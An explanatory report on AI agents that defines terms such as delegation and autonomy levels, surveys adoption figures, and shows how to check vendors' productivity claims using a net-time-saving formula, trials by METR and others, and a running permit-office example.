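# Preparing society for AI agents: productivity, readiness, public engagement and accountability

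## What AI agents are and where they already act

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use them mainly to write and fix software, and some government departments have begun to use them to sort correspondence and handle permits. The idea of an agent is much older than these models. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), a report on a 2025 Oxford symposium, traces one influential definition to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 defined an agent as a system that acts by itself, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Language models added a general way to turn a plain-language instruction into a series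 of working steps.

### One permit application, step by step

When a café owner applies to a town's permit office to put tables on the pavement, a clerk can paste the application into a chatbot and ask which rules apply. The chatbot returns a paragraph, but the clerk still has to find the current by-law, look up the width of the pavement, write the decision and enter it in the register. *Agentic AI*, a paper for the European Commission (Gabaliņa, Yevdokymova and Zepcan, 2026), describes this kind of use as a single pass, in which the system responds to a prompt and then stays inactive until the next one.

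With an agent, the clerk instead gives a goal, such as to process this application under the pavement-seating rules and file the result. The model first generates a plan, which might be to read the application, find the rules, compare the two, and then draft and file a letter. Next it generates a command for a tool, in this case a search of the by-law database. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. Suppose the by-law requires 1.5 metres of clear pavement for pedestrians. The model's next command goes to the town's mapping system, which returns a pavement width of 3.2 metres. The owner wants tables to a depth of 2 metres, which would leave only 1.2 metres clear.

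The check fails, so the agent changes its plan. Instead of an approval, it drafts a letter offering the owner a depth of 1.7 metres, compares the draft with the by-law again, enters it in the register and sends it. The agent keeps issuing commands, reading the results and revising its plan until it reaches the goal or runs into a limit.

The same cycle can carry a mistake from one step into the next. If the database search returns a by-law that the council repealed last year, the agent uses the wrong rule in the comparison, the letter and the register, and no clerk handles the file along the way. A user can discard a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but a letter that the town has sent and registered may bind the town.

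Chatbots and agents overlap in practice, since some chatbots now act and some people use agents just to chat. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from ChatGPT and from Codex, an agent that OpenAI sells for programming and other work. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges on Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% on ChatGPT.

In the permit office example, the town is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Delegation* is the town's transfer of the task to the agent, together with the authority the task needs. *Authority* is the set of actions the agent may take, with limits such as amount, time and purpose. For example, the agent may read applications, search by-laws and approve seating of up to 20 square metres for the current season, but it may not refuse an application or waive a fee.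 The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent. Often one firm trains the language model and another builds the permit software around it, so both are developers. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an agent for its own tasks or offers it to its customers.

Here the town is both principal and deployer, but different parties can hold these roles. When a bank offers its customers a payments agent, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal. If the café owner had used a personal agent to fill in the form, two agents with different principals would have dealt with each other.

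### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, tried to settle the terms used to describe AI agents. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* gathers existing definitions and maps their features onto the OECD's own definition of an AI system. All 18 sources it reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data, according to PPC Land's trade-press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

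The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, restates the two resulting definitions. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, uses tools when it needs them to reach specific goals, and adapts as inputs and circumstances change. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents", which divide up tasks, collaborate and pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. The permit agent above is an AI agent. The town would have agentic AI if it ran separate agents for intake, the legal check and the site plan, with a fourth assigning the work.

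Few others keep to this distinction. Gabaliņa and colleagues draw it more sharply, limiting an AI agent to one bounded task. But Johnston and colleagues call Codex an agentic tool whether a user runs one agent or several. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, uses "agentic AI" and "AI agents" interchangeably. A large survey of programmers by the website Stack Overflow, which the OECD paper cites for its data on uptake, defines agents as operating with "minimal to no direct human intervention", which arguably excludes a permit agent that waits for a clerk's approval. Regulators have added their own definitions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares official texts from the European Commission, the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales, among others.

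A supplier's contract for an "agentic" product may cover one agent or twenty, and a survey's count of agent users may include firms with a chatbot on their website.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The OECD uses "autonomy" to mean a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, which involves forming goals independently and adapting a strategy over the long term. The permit agent could have a lot of autonomy but hardly any agency, because the town sets the goal. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper describes four levels of autonomy, and the office could process the café's application at any of them.

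| Level of autonomy | What the system may do | The letter to the café owner |
|---|---|---|
| No-action | Recommend; a person decides and acts | The agent suggests 1.7 metres, and the clerk writes and sends the letter |
| Low-action | Act only after a person approves | The finished letter waits until the clerk approves it |
| Medium-action | Act unless a person steps in | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
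| High-action | Act with no human involvement | The letter goes out at once |

The low-action level depends on an *approval gate*, a point where the agent must stop until a person approves the next action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) bases a similar scale on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. More usefully, the paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A town that buys a better model therefore does not have to give it more autonomy.

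However, speakers at the symposium that Simon and colleagues summarise argued that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring human involvement often defeats the purpose of using one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risk to people increases as they cede control, so nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Both sides accept that usefulness and risk tend to rise together, but they disagree about how much autonomy agents should have.

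Autonomy alone is also a poor measure of danger. Simon and colleagues cite a framework by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that adds the size of a system's effects, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. A thermostat runs unsupervised without worrying anyone, but a town should probably worry about an agent that drafts demolition orders, even if a clerk approves each one.

### How widely organisations use agents

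The best-measured figures come from the Codex logs, because they record what people did rather than what managers remember or hope. Johnston and colleagues looked at everyone who had been active on ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, using data up to June 2026. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an employer and nearly all of OpenAI's own staff. Weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between the start of January and the start of June.

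A small group of users delegates a large amount of work to Codex. It produced 16.5% of all the text and code that personal accounts generated on the two products, 63.3% of what employers' accounts generated and 99.8% of what OpenAI's staff generated.

These numbers cover only OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's employees and paid contractors wrote the study. The numbers leave out rival agents and whatever ChatGPT itself does with tools, so they understate the use of agents among OpenAI's customers. They also leave out everyone who uses no OpenAI product, so 17.3% is not a share of all workers. The figures are from June, and at that rate of growth the share in December is probably a good deal higher.

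Official statistics are broader but mostly count AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of American businesses from December 2025 to early May 2026. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, found that about 35% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, though only a tenth of those users described their use as extensive. The ONS's list of technologies includes language models and robotics but not agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which combines the two things a planner would most want to separate.

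Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, commissioned interviews with 3,500 businesses for its *AI Adoption Research*, which found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of businesses overall. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and Codex had its first limited release only that April, so the figure is best read as a starting point.

Surveys of managers give much higher numbers. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, meaning they had moved past trials in at least one part of the business. The share was 27% the year before. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Many organisations seem to be scaling agents somewhere, but few are doing so in any given department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, across all 1,719 respondents,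 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

Companies that sell AI services report the highest figures. In a survey by the outsourcing firm Genpact, 79% of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 20% said their organisations used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). IBM surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI and found that 48% had agents acting across workflows (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). Because these executives were responsible for AI, they are a poor sample for estimating how common it is.

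Estimates of how many firms use AI vary partly because they weight firms differently. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares two estimates of American firms' AI use in late 2025, 18% and 78%. The lower counts every firm equally, while the higher weights firms by their number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) applies both methods to the same Census survey. Weighting by employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The ONS attributes such differences partly to who answers the survey, since senior executives tend to report whether their firm uses any AI anywhere.

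Headlines often combine those who use agents with those who only plan to. About half of the programmers in the Stack Overflow survey "use or plan to use" agents. BCG (2025) reported, from a survey of 2,102 executives run with MIT Sloan Management Review, that 35% of companies were exploring agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon. "Exploring" may mean having a working system or only a presentation about one. Census data on AI in general allow a rough check on such plans. In the survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, taken around the turn of the year, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. By early May, when most of that period had passed, the measured share had not risen above 20%.

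At the end of 2026, agents seem to be routine in software work and at a sizeable minority of large companies, but still uncommon at small companies and rare among private individuals. Their use is growing so fast that any of these statements could be out of date within months.

### What current agents can do

A current agent can read and change files, run programs, search databases and operate other software, and can keep working through a job that would take a person a full working day. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced human. The share of personal Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than a tenth of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. A request doesn't show that the agent finished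 the job, but people seldom keep delegating work that comes back useless. Another indirect sign is that 32% of respondents to a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build it with coding agents instead.

Outside programming, the evidence is thinner and consists mostly of examples. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (2026), which draws on interviews in 25 organisations, mentions agents that scan code for security flaws and help respond to attacks. It also mentions agents in government that sort incoming letters, work out which legal provisions apply to a query, and speed up planning and permit procedures. The pavement application is therefore close to work that agents already do.

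Whether a town should hand over such work depends on what it gains, whether it is ready and who is in charge. The gain is the hour the clerk saves, minus the time spent instructing the agent and checking the letter. Readiness includes whether the by-law database is up to date and whether anyone could still process applications by hand if the agent failed. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) raises concerns about governments' own readiness, arguing that the capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Someone must also be in charge when the agent makes a mistake. If the letter to the café owner relies on the repealed by-law, somebody at the town hall has to notice and have the power to withdraw it, and somebody has to pay for the tables the owner has already bought.

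## Checking a claim that agents save time

Suppose a supplier tells the permit office that its agent can process a pavement-seating application in four minutes, while a clerk needs an hour. Both figures could be true without the office saving anything, because the four minutes are the agent's and the office pays for the clerk's. The office needs to know the *net time saving*, which is the time a task takes by hand, minus the time a person spends instructing the agent, checking its work and redoing its failures:

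S = h − (i + r + p·h)

Here h is the time it takes to do the task by hand, i the time to instruct the agent, r the time to review its result, and p the share of results that someone has to redo by hand. S is the average time saved per task.

### Working through the formula

Suppose the clerk takes 60 minutes to handle an application by hand. With the agent, the clerk spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 15 minutes checking the letter. If one letter in five is so bad that the clerk starts again by hand, redoing the work adds an average of 12 minutes per application. The average total is then 32 minutes, so the office saves 28 minutes per application.

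| Share redone by hand (p) | Clerk's time per application | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 20% | 32 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 67% | 60 minutes | none |
| 80% | 68 minutes | 8 minutes lost |

Even an agent that never fails saves only 40 of the 60 minutes, so the clerk can work at most three times as fast until checking gets quicker. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives the general rule that the time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the speed-up, however good the model is. If an application took only 20 minutes by hand, even an agent that made no mistakes would save no time, because instruction and review would take just as long.

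The formula is rough. It assumes the clerk redoes the whole task after every failure, although a clerk can often fix a wrong paragraph in a couple of minutes. It leaves out waiting time, which is reasonable only if the clerk has other work to do meanwhile. It also leaves out the price of the software, the weeks spent setting it up and other people's time.

A bigger problem is that it rewards careless review. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write without AI. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the checking and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst's measured time saving is larger, but somebody else will have to find the two errors.

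*GDPval*, a paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses nearly the same formula. It compares AI models with experienced professionals on computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, and estimates the times for 220 of the tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, needed about four and a half, so it was 90 times as fast. But reviewing the model's work took a professional 109 minutes, and graders preferred that work to the human's only 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the other 61%, the average time per task, including the model's time and the review, is about 360 minutes, and the speed-up shrinks to 1.12 times. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Trying GPT-4o once and then fixing the result took longer than working by hand, and trying it repeatedly took longer still.

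These calculations are strict, since a result that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Graders most often described GPT-5's failures as "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the minimum speed-up and puts the maximum at about 3.6, which assumes that every result passes review. But the calculations are also generous because they leave out i, as GDPval's tasks come with full written instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened those instructions.

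Models have improved a lot since then. If a current model left 20% of the work to redo, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up of about 2.1 times. If review still took 109 minutes, no model could give a speed-up of more than 3.7 times.

### What each kind of evidence can hide

Suppliers rarely publish i, r or p, so buyers have to work out what the suppliers' evidence measures. The usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are vendor case studies, self-reports, usage logs, before-and-after comparisons and randomised experiments. This ranking is only a guide, because a careful log analysis is better evidence than a sloppy experiment.

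A vendor picks its own case studies, and customers who gave up on the product don't appear in them. The figures may also not measure time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. It also reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week with no human-written code. Both figures could be accurate even if reviewing the code takes engineers as much time as AI saves them.

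Surveys that ask people how much time they save are cheap, and they cover work that nobody has timed. But people can be satisfied with a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Satisfaction was 86%, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found that perceived effects were mostly positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave many more neutral and negative results.

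Usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory. The Codex logs that Johnston and colleagues analysed are good evidence of how much people delegate, but not of how much time they save by delegating. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of characters that programmers typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users, which could mean more work done or just longer programs. Logs can also reveal problems that individual users never see. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, where individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

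A before-and-after comparison mixes the agent's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. If the permit office compared March with July, the start of the café season would also affect the result. A comparison group without the agent helps, but people who volunteer for a new tool probably differ from those who don't.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the agent or which tasks it may be used for, so a difference larger than luck would produce is probably due to the agent. But the tasks may be artificial, the sample may be small, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without the agent, so an experiment shows the average effect but not exactly how often the agent helped.

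### Ju and Aral's advertising experiment

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on agents as co-workers, conducted in October 2024. The researchers recruited 2,234 Americans online to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned each participant to work with another person or an AI agent, and revealed which only afterwards. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat window.

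The agent ran on GPT-4o. It could see the whole workspace, and every ten seconds the software prompted it to decide whether to act. It could send messages, write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones with DALL-E 3. It could not submit an advertisement, so a person always took that last step.

The teams produced 11,024 advertisements. Participants with an agent submitted 50% more per worker than participants with a human partner. Because a human pair has two workers, one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many advertisements as a pair.

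A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text from the human-agent teams scored 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower, but raters said they were about equally likely to click on either group's advertisements. The human-agent teams' advertisements were also more similar to each other in wording.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads got about 5 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Overall, the two kinds of team did equally well on click rate, cost per click and reading time. Each extra point of text quality went with about 3.5% more clicks, but the human-agent teams' text scored only a third of a point higher. Ju and Aral estimate that this difference raised the click rate by about 1%.

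The logs also show that people with an agent made 73% fewer edits by hand but sent 56% more messages, so some of the typing they saved went into writing instructions. Those who delegated more of the writing got better text but submitted fewer advertisements, perhaps because they were less engaged. These are only correlations, because the amount of delegation was not randomly assigned.

Ju and Aral acknowledge that their experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't provide h, the time by hand. Human pairs had to talk, and both partners had to confirm each submission, so working without a human partner might explain part of the 50%. If one person alone would have made as many advertisements as one person with the agent, the agent added nothing to the quantity. Earlier studies make that unlikely, but the possibility weakens the suggestion that an agent can partly replace an extra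 colleague.

The results are even less informative about autonomous work, because a person sat beside the agent for the whole 40 minutes and approved whatever went out. The permit office would want to give its agent a job, leave for the afternoon and check the work later, which nobody did here. The participants were also members of the public rather than advertising staff, and the model is now more than two years old, so newer models may not share its weakness with images.

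### METR's trials with software developers

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that sceptics of AI productivity cite most. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's later summary (2026).

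The trial is now mostly of historical interest, because both the tools and people's skill in using them have changed. METR (2025) already worried that readers would conclude from it that AI tools were generally useless. The sample was also small. Lijo re-analysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% for a typical task, or 24% in total hours. With a method better suited to so few developers, the interval around the 19% just includes zero. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

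METR started a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR called the data an unreliable signal. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that posts nonetheless soon presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

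Developers had come to depend on AI tools, which made the tools' effect hard to measure. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

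METR thinks the missing people and tasks are the ones with the most to gain from AI, so its estimates are probably too low. This assumes that developers can tell in advance where AI will help, which the first trial gave some reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, modestly supports the assumption. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers seem to have some idea of where AI will help, even if their numerical forecasts are inaccurate.

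METR has considered shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from holding back tasks but would probably deter more of them from joining. An employer can take the simpler step of measuring how long the work takes before introducing the agent, because staff may not agree to go back to working without it a year later.

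### Field studies in software and customer service

Microsoft gave its engineers two coding agents in early 2026, its own Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers and counted their merged pull requests (batches of code changes that a project has accepted). They compared early adopters with a forecast based on engineers who used neither tool. Over about four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. As expected, the gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date three months earlier.

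This is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison, but the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. The outcome is a count of changes, which may be smaller or worse than before, and it doesn't directly measure time. If hours and the size of changes stayed the same, 24% more output would mean about 19% less time per change. Several engineers said they took on work they would otherwise have skipped, which may be valuable but isn't time saved. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and they found about twice as large a gain for Copilot CLI as for its rival.

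Randomised field experiments with earlier coding assistants had mixed results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite some that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a clear increase. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a trial with 4,867 developers at several large companies, in which the average gain was 26%.

The best evidence for an occupation other than programming comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. An agent answered standard questions for 302 of the workers, who supervised it while handling their other chats themselves. The other 345 had no agent.

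Chats on questions suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter. Such chats made up only 5.8% of the total, and chats overall became 3.2% shorter. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the suitable chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

Workers took over from the agent in 65% of the chats it started. Compared with similar chats that a person handled from the beginning, these lasted about 10% longer when the worker stepped in unprompted, 19% longer when software flagged a technical problem, and 41% longer when it flagged an unhappy customer. The agent finished the other 35% alone, in about 65% less time than a person. A supplier could truthfully advertise a time saving of 65%, 17% or 3% from this one trial.

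Workers handled about three chats at once, so ending one a minute sooner doesn't necessarily save a minute of labour. The agent may still have freed some of their attention, since their other chats became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings. In a companion experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI supported the workers' side of the conversation instead of taking over chats. Service interactions improved, but the workers resolved no more problems.

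Randomised trials of agents in office work are harder to find. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) is the registry entry for one, planned for 17 to 27 February 2026 with about 2,000 employees at a large company. The trial randomly assigns each employee to one of four groups and compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot. The main outcome is the quality of the work, and time is a secondary one. The entry was last updated two days into the trial, so it gives the design but no results. Registration is still useful because readers can later check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers chose beforehand.

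### Why felt and measured savings differ

Developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which participants underestimated the benefit. The freelance programmers, who all built the same small web server, finished 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%. People can overestimate or underestimate the time a tool saves, so applying a fixed discount to their estimates won't give the real saving.

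The main reason is probably that someone who has just finished a task with an agent never sees h, the time it would have taken by hand, and has to guess. An experienced developer working on familiar code may underestimate how fast they would have been without the agent.

Mistaking easier work for faster work doesn't seem enough to explain people's estimates of the time agents save them. In a survey of engineers reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), mental load had almost no correlation (0.11) with the hours that people said they saved. While 51% said that agents had reduced the load, 31% said they had increased it. One engineer did more work but found that "my brain gets much more tired".

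Some of the gap comes from what surveys ask. The same survey's question about hours covered only the respondent's own tool, so it didn't count time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. If an engineer saves an hour and a colleague spends an hour fixing the result, the question records a saving of one hour. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* points out that a question asking only whether people agree that AI made them more productive can record a loss only as disagreement.

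AI may also change the finished work. Some developers in METR's follow-up said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they chose to write. Timing tasks doesn't measure these differences, and people asked in a survey how many hours they saved have no clear way to account for them.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

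Novices have usually gained more than experienced workers from AI assistants that suggest text or code. In the trial with 4,867 developers, juniors got most of the benefit, and seniors who knew their code well got little or none. Lijo cites a study of customer support in which less-skilled workers resolved 30% more problems an hour. The most skilled gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

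Agents may be changing the pattern of AI mainly helping beginners. At Microsoft, merged pull requests increased more for engineers with short or long service than for those in the middle, and more for junior engineers and senior managers than for mid-level engineers. The figure for people in their first year is doubtful, because new staff speed up anyway as they settle in. But the gain for the longest-serving engineers doesn't fit the earlier pattern.

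A novice has a large h, so there is more time to save. An expert has a smaller h but can give better instructions, check results faster and redo fewer of them. The experienced developers studied in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) planned before they started and checked everything the agent produced. They found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones.

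The following numbers for the permit office are invented. A new clerk takes 120 minutes to write a letter by hand. With the agent, the clerk spends 5 minutes on instructions and 30 on review, and redoes 30% of the letters by hand, which saves an average of 49 minutes per letter, or 41%. An experienced clerk takes 45 minutes by hand. With the agent, that clerk spends 5 minutes on instructions and 10 on review, and redoes 20% of the letters, which saves an average of 21 minutes, or 47%. The new clerk saves more minutes but the experienced clerk saves a larger share, so anyone claiming that one group benefits more should state which measure they are using. The new clerk is also more likely to approve a letter that cites the repealed by-law.

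### Testing a claim and a checklist

The permit office can run its own small trial. For a few months, it randomly assigns each new application to be handled with or without the agent, and everyone who works on an application records the time they spend on it. Someone who doesn't know which applications the agent handled then checks the finished letters.

Such a trial can only detect large effects. Lijo calculates that a study with 246 tasks, like METR's, can reliably detect a difference of about 25%, while detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,350 tasks. An office with a few hundred applications a year can therefore test whether an agent halves the work, but a 5% saving would be too small to detect.

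For claims that come from somebody else, these questions catch most of the problems in the studies above:

1. Is the figure about time, output or opinion? A 24% rise in output is not a 24% cut in time.
2. Whose minutes does it include? Look for instruction, review and redoing, and for the colleagues and customers who deal with the results.
3. What share of all the work does it cover? A large saving on 6% of chats is a small saving overall.
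4. What is the comparison, and did chance or the users decide who got the agent?
5. Which people or tasks dropped out, and would they have made the result better or worse?
6. Did anyone check the quality of the finished work without knowing how it was made?
7. How many people took part, and how wide is the margin of error?
8. Which version of the agent did they test, and when?
9. Who ran the study, what do they sell, and did they choose the outcome in advance?
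10. If the supplier says that no review is needed, how many results has someone checked? By Lijo's rule of thumb, showing that fewer than 1% are faulty takes about 300 checked results in a row without a fault, all from the same kind of task.
11. What does the formula give with the office's own h, i and r, and how high can p go before the saving disappears?

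## Working out what the savings mean for firms, jobs and the economy

Suppose the permit office runs its trial and finds that the agent saves 28 minutes per application. At 400 applications a year, that saves about 187 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time clerk's working year. The town can't cut a ninth of a clerk's job, so unless the clerk has other useful work to do, the wage bill stays the same and the town issues the same number of permits.

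Even if there are more applications to process, a later step may hold them up. If every permit also needs approval from the fire service, which takes three weeks, a faster clerk only makes the queue there longer. Imas makes the same point about programmers in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026. Someone who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for it to be reviewed and sit through meetings.

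People can also use the time they save to do better work. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that Imas summarises, AI support cut the number of scan readings by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose by 29%. Finding more cancers probably matters more to patients, but a count of scans per hour would not include that gain.

### Adding up the savings

An organisation can estimate what agents might save it overall by multiplying three shares:

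Saving as a share of labour cost = a × u × c

Here a is the share of labour cost that goes on tasks suitable for agents, u is the share of those tasks (by cost) for which staff actually use agents, and c is the cost saving on each task where they do. c has to include everything in the formula for net time saving, plus the price of the agent. The permit office saves 28 minutes out of 60, or 47%. If the software costs as much per application as ten minutes of the clerk's time, c falls to 30%.

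Suppose a town has a payroll of €10 million, and 20% of that, or €2 million, pays for tasks suitable for agents. If staff use agents for half of this work, agents affect €1 million of it, and a 30% saving on that is €300,000. The town therefore saves 3% of its labour cost (20% × 50% × 30%).

Because the shares multiply, small doubts about each one add up quickly. Halving all three reduces the saving to an eighth. The cases below are invented, but none of them is absurd:

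| Case | Suitable tasks (a) | Agents used (u) | Saving per task (c) | Saving in labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 30% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Worked example | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Ambitious | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The same calculation works for a country. In American business, pay and benefits make up 52.7% of the value of output, so a 3% saving in labour cost is worth about 1.6% of output. If employers took five years to achieve it and put the freed hours to equally productive use, output per hour would grow about 0.6 percentage points a year faster. That is a large effect by the standards of economic policy, but other influences on national statistics could easily obscure it.

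### What the formula leaves out

Reorganisation costs money before it saves any. If a firm with 100 staff moves two of them to redesigning its work around agents, output drops by about 2% for the year. The statistics count the two people's hours but not the better procedures they create. If those procedures later let the same 100 people produce 3% more, measured productivity falls and then rises, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. Imas cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the same problem with earlier computing, which estimates that counting the unrecorded investment that went with software and hardware would put productivity 15.9% above the official level.

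The formula also leaves out gains that don't come from doing existing work more cheaply. Imas summarises a survey in which Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 corporate executives mostly about their firms' finances. The answers implied that AI had raised revenue per worker in 2025 by roughly 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and by 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Most of the increase came from new products and reaching customers more effectively, not from lower costs. Such gains may be larger for a single firm than anything in the table, but they partly cancel out across a country because some of the new customers used to buy from a competitor.

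The gains from faster research are harder to quantify. A cheaper permit process is a one-off improvement, but quicker discovery of drugs or materials could raise growth year after year, and a × u × c would not include that effect.

The formula can even underestimate savings in ordinary office work. In the Alibaba customer-service trial, multiplying the share of suitable chats by the time saved on them gives an overall reduction in chat time of about 1%. The measured reduction was 3.2%, apparently because the workers' other chats became shorter too.

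### What executives report and expect

The broadest check on these calculations so far is *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to ask the same questions of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

Of these firms, 69% used AI. Yet more than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

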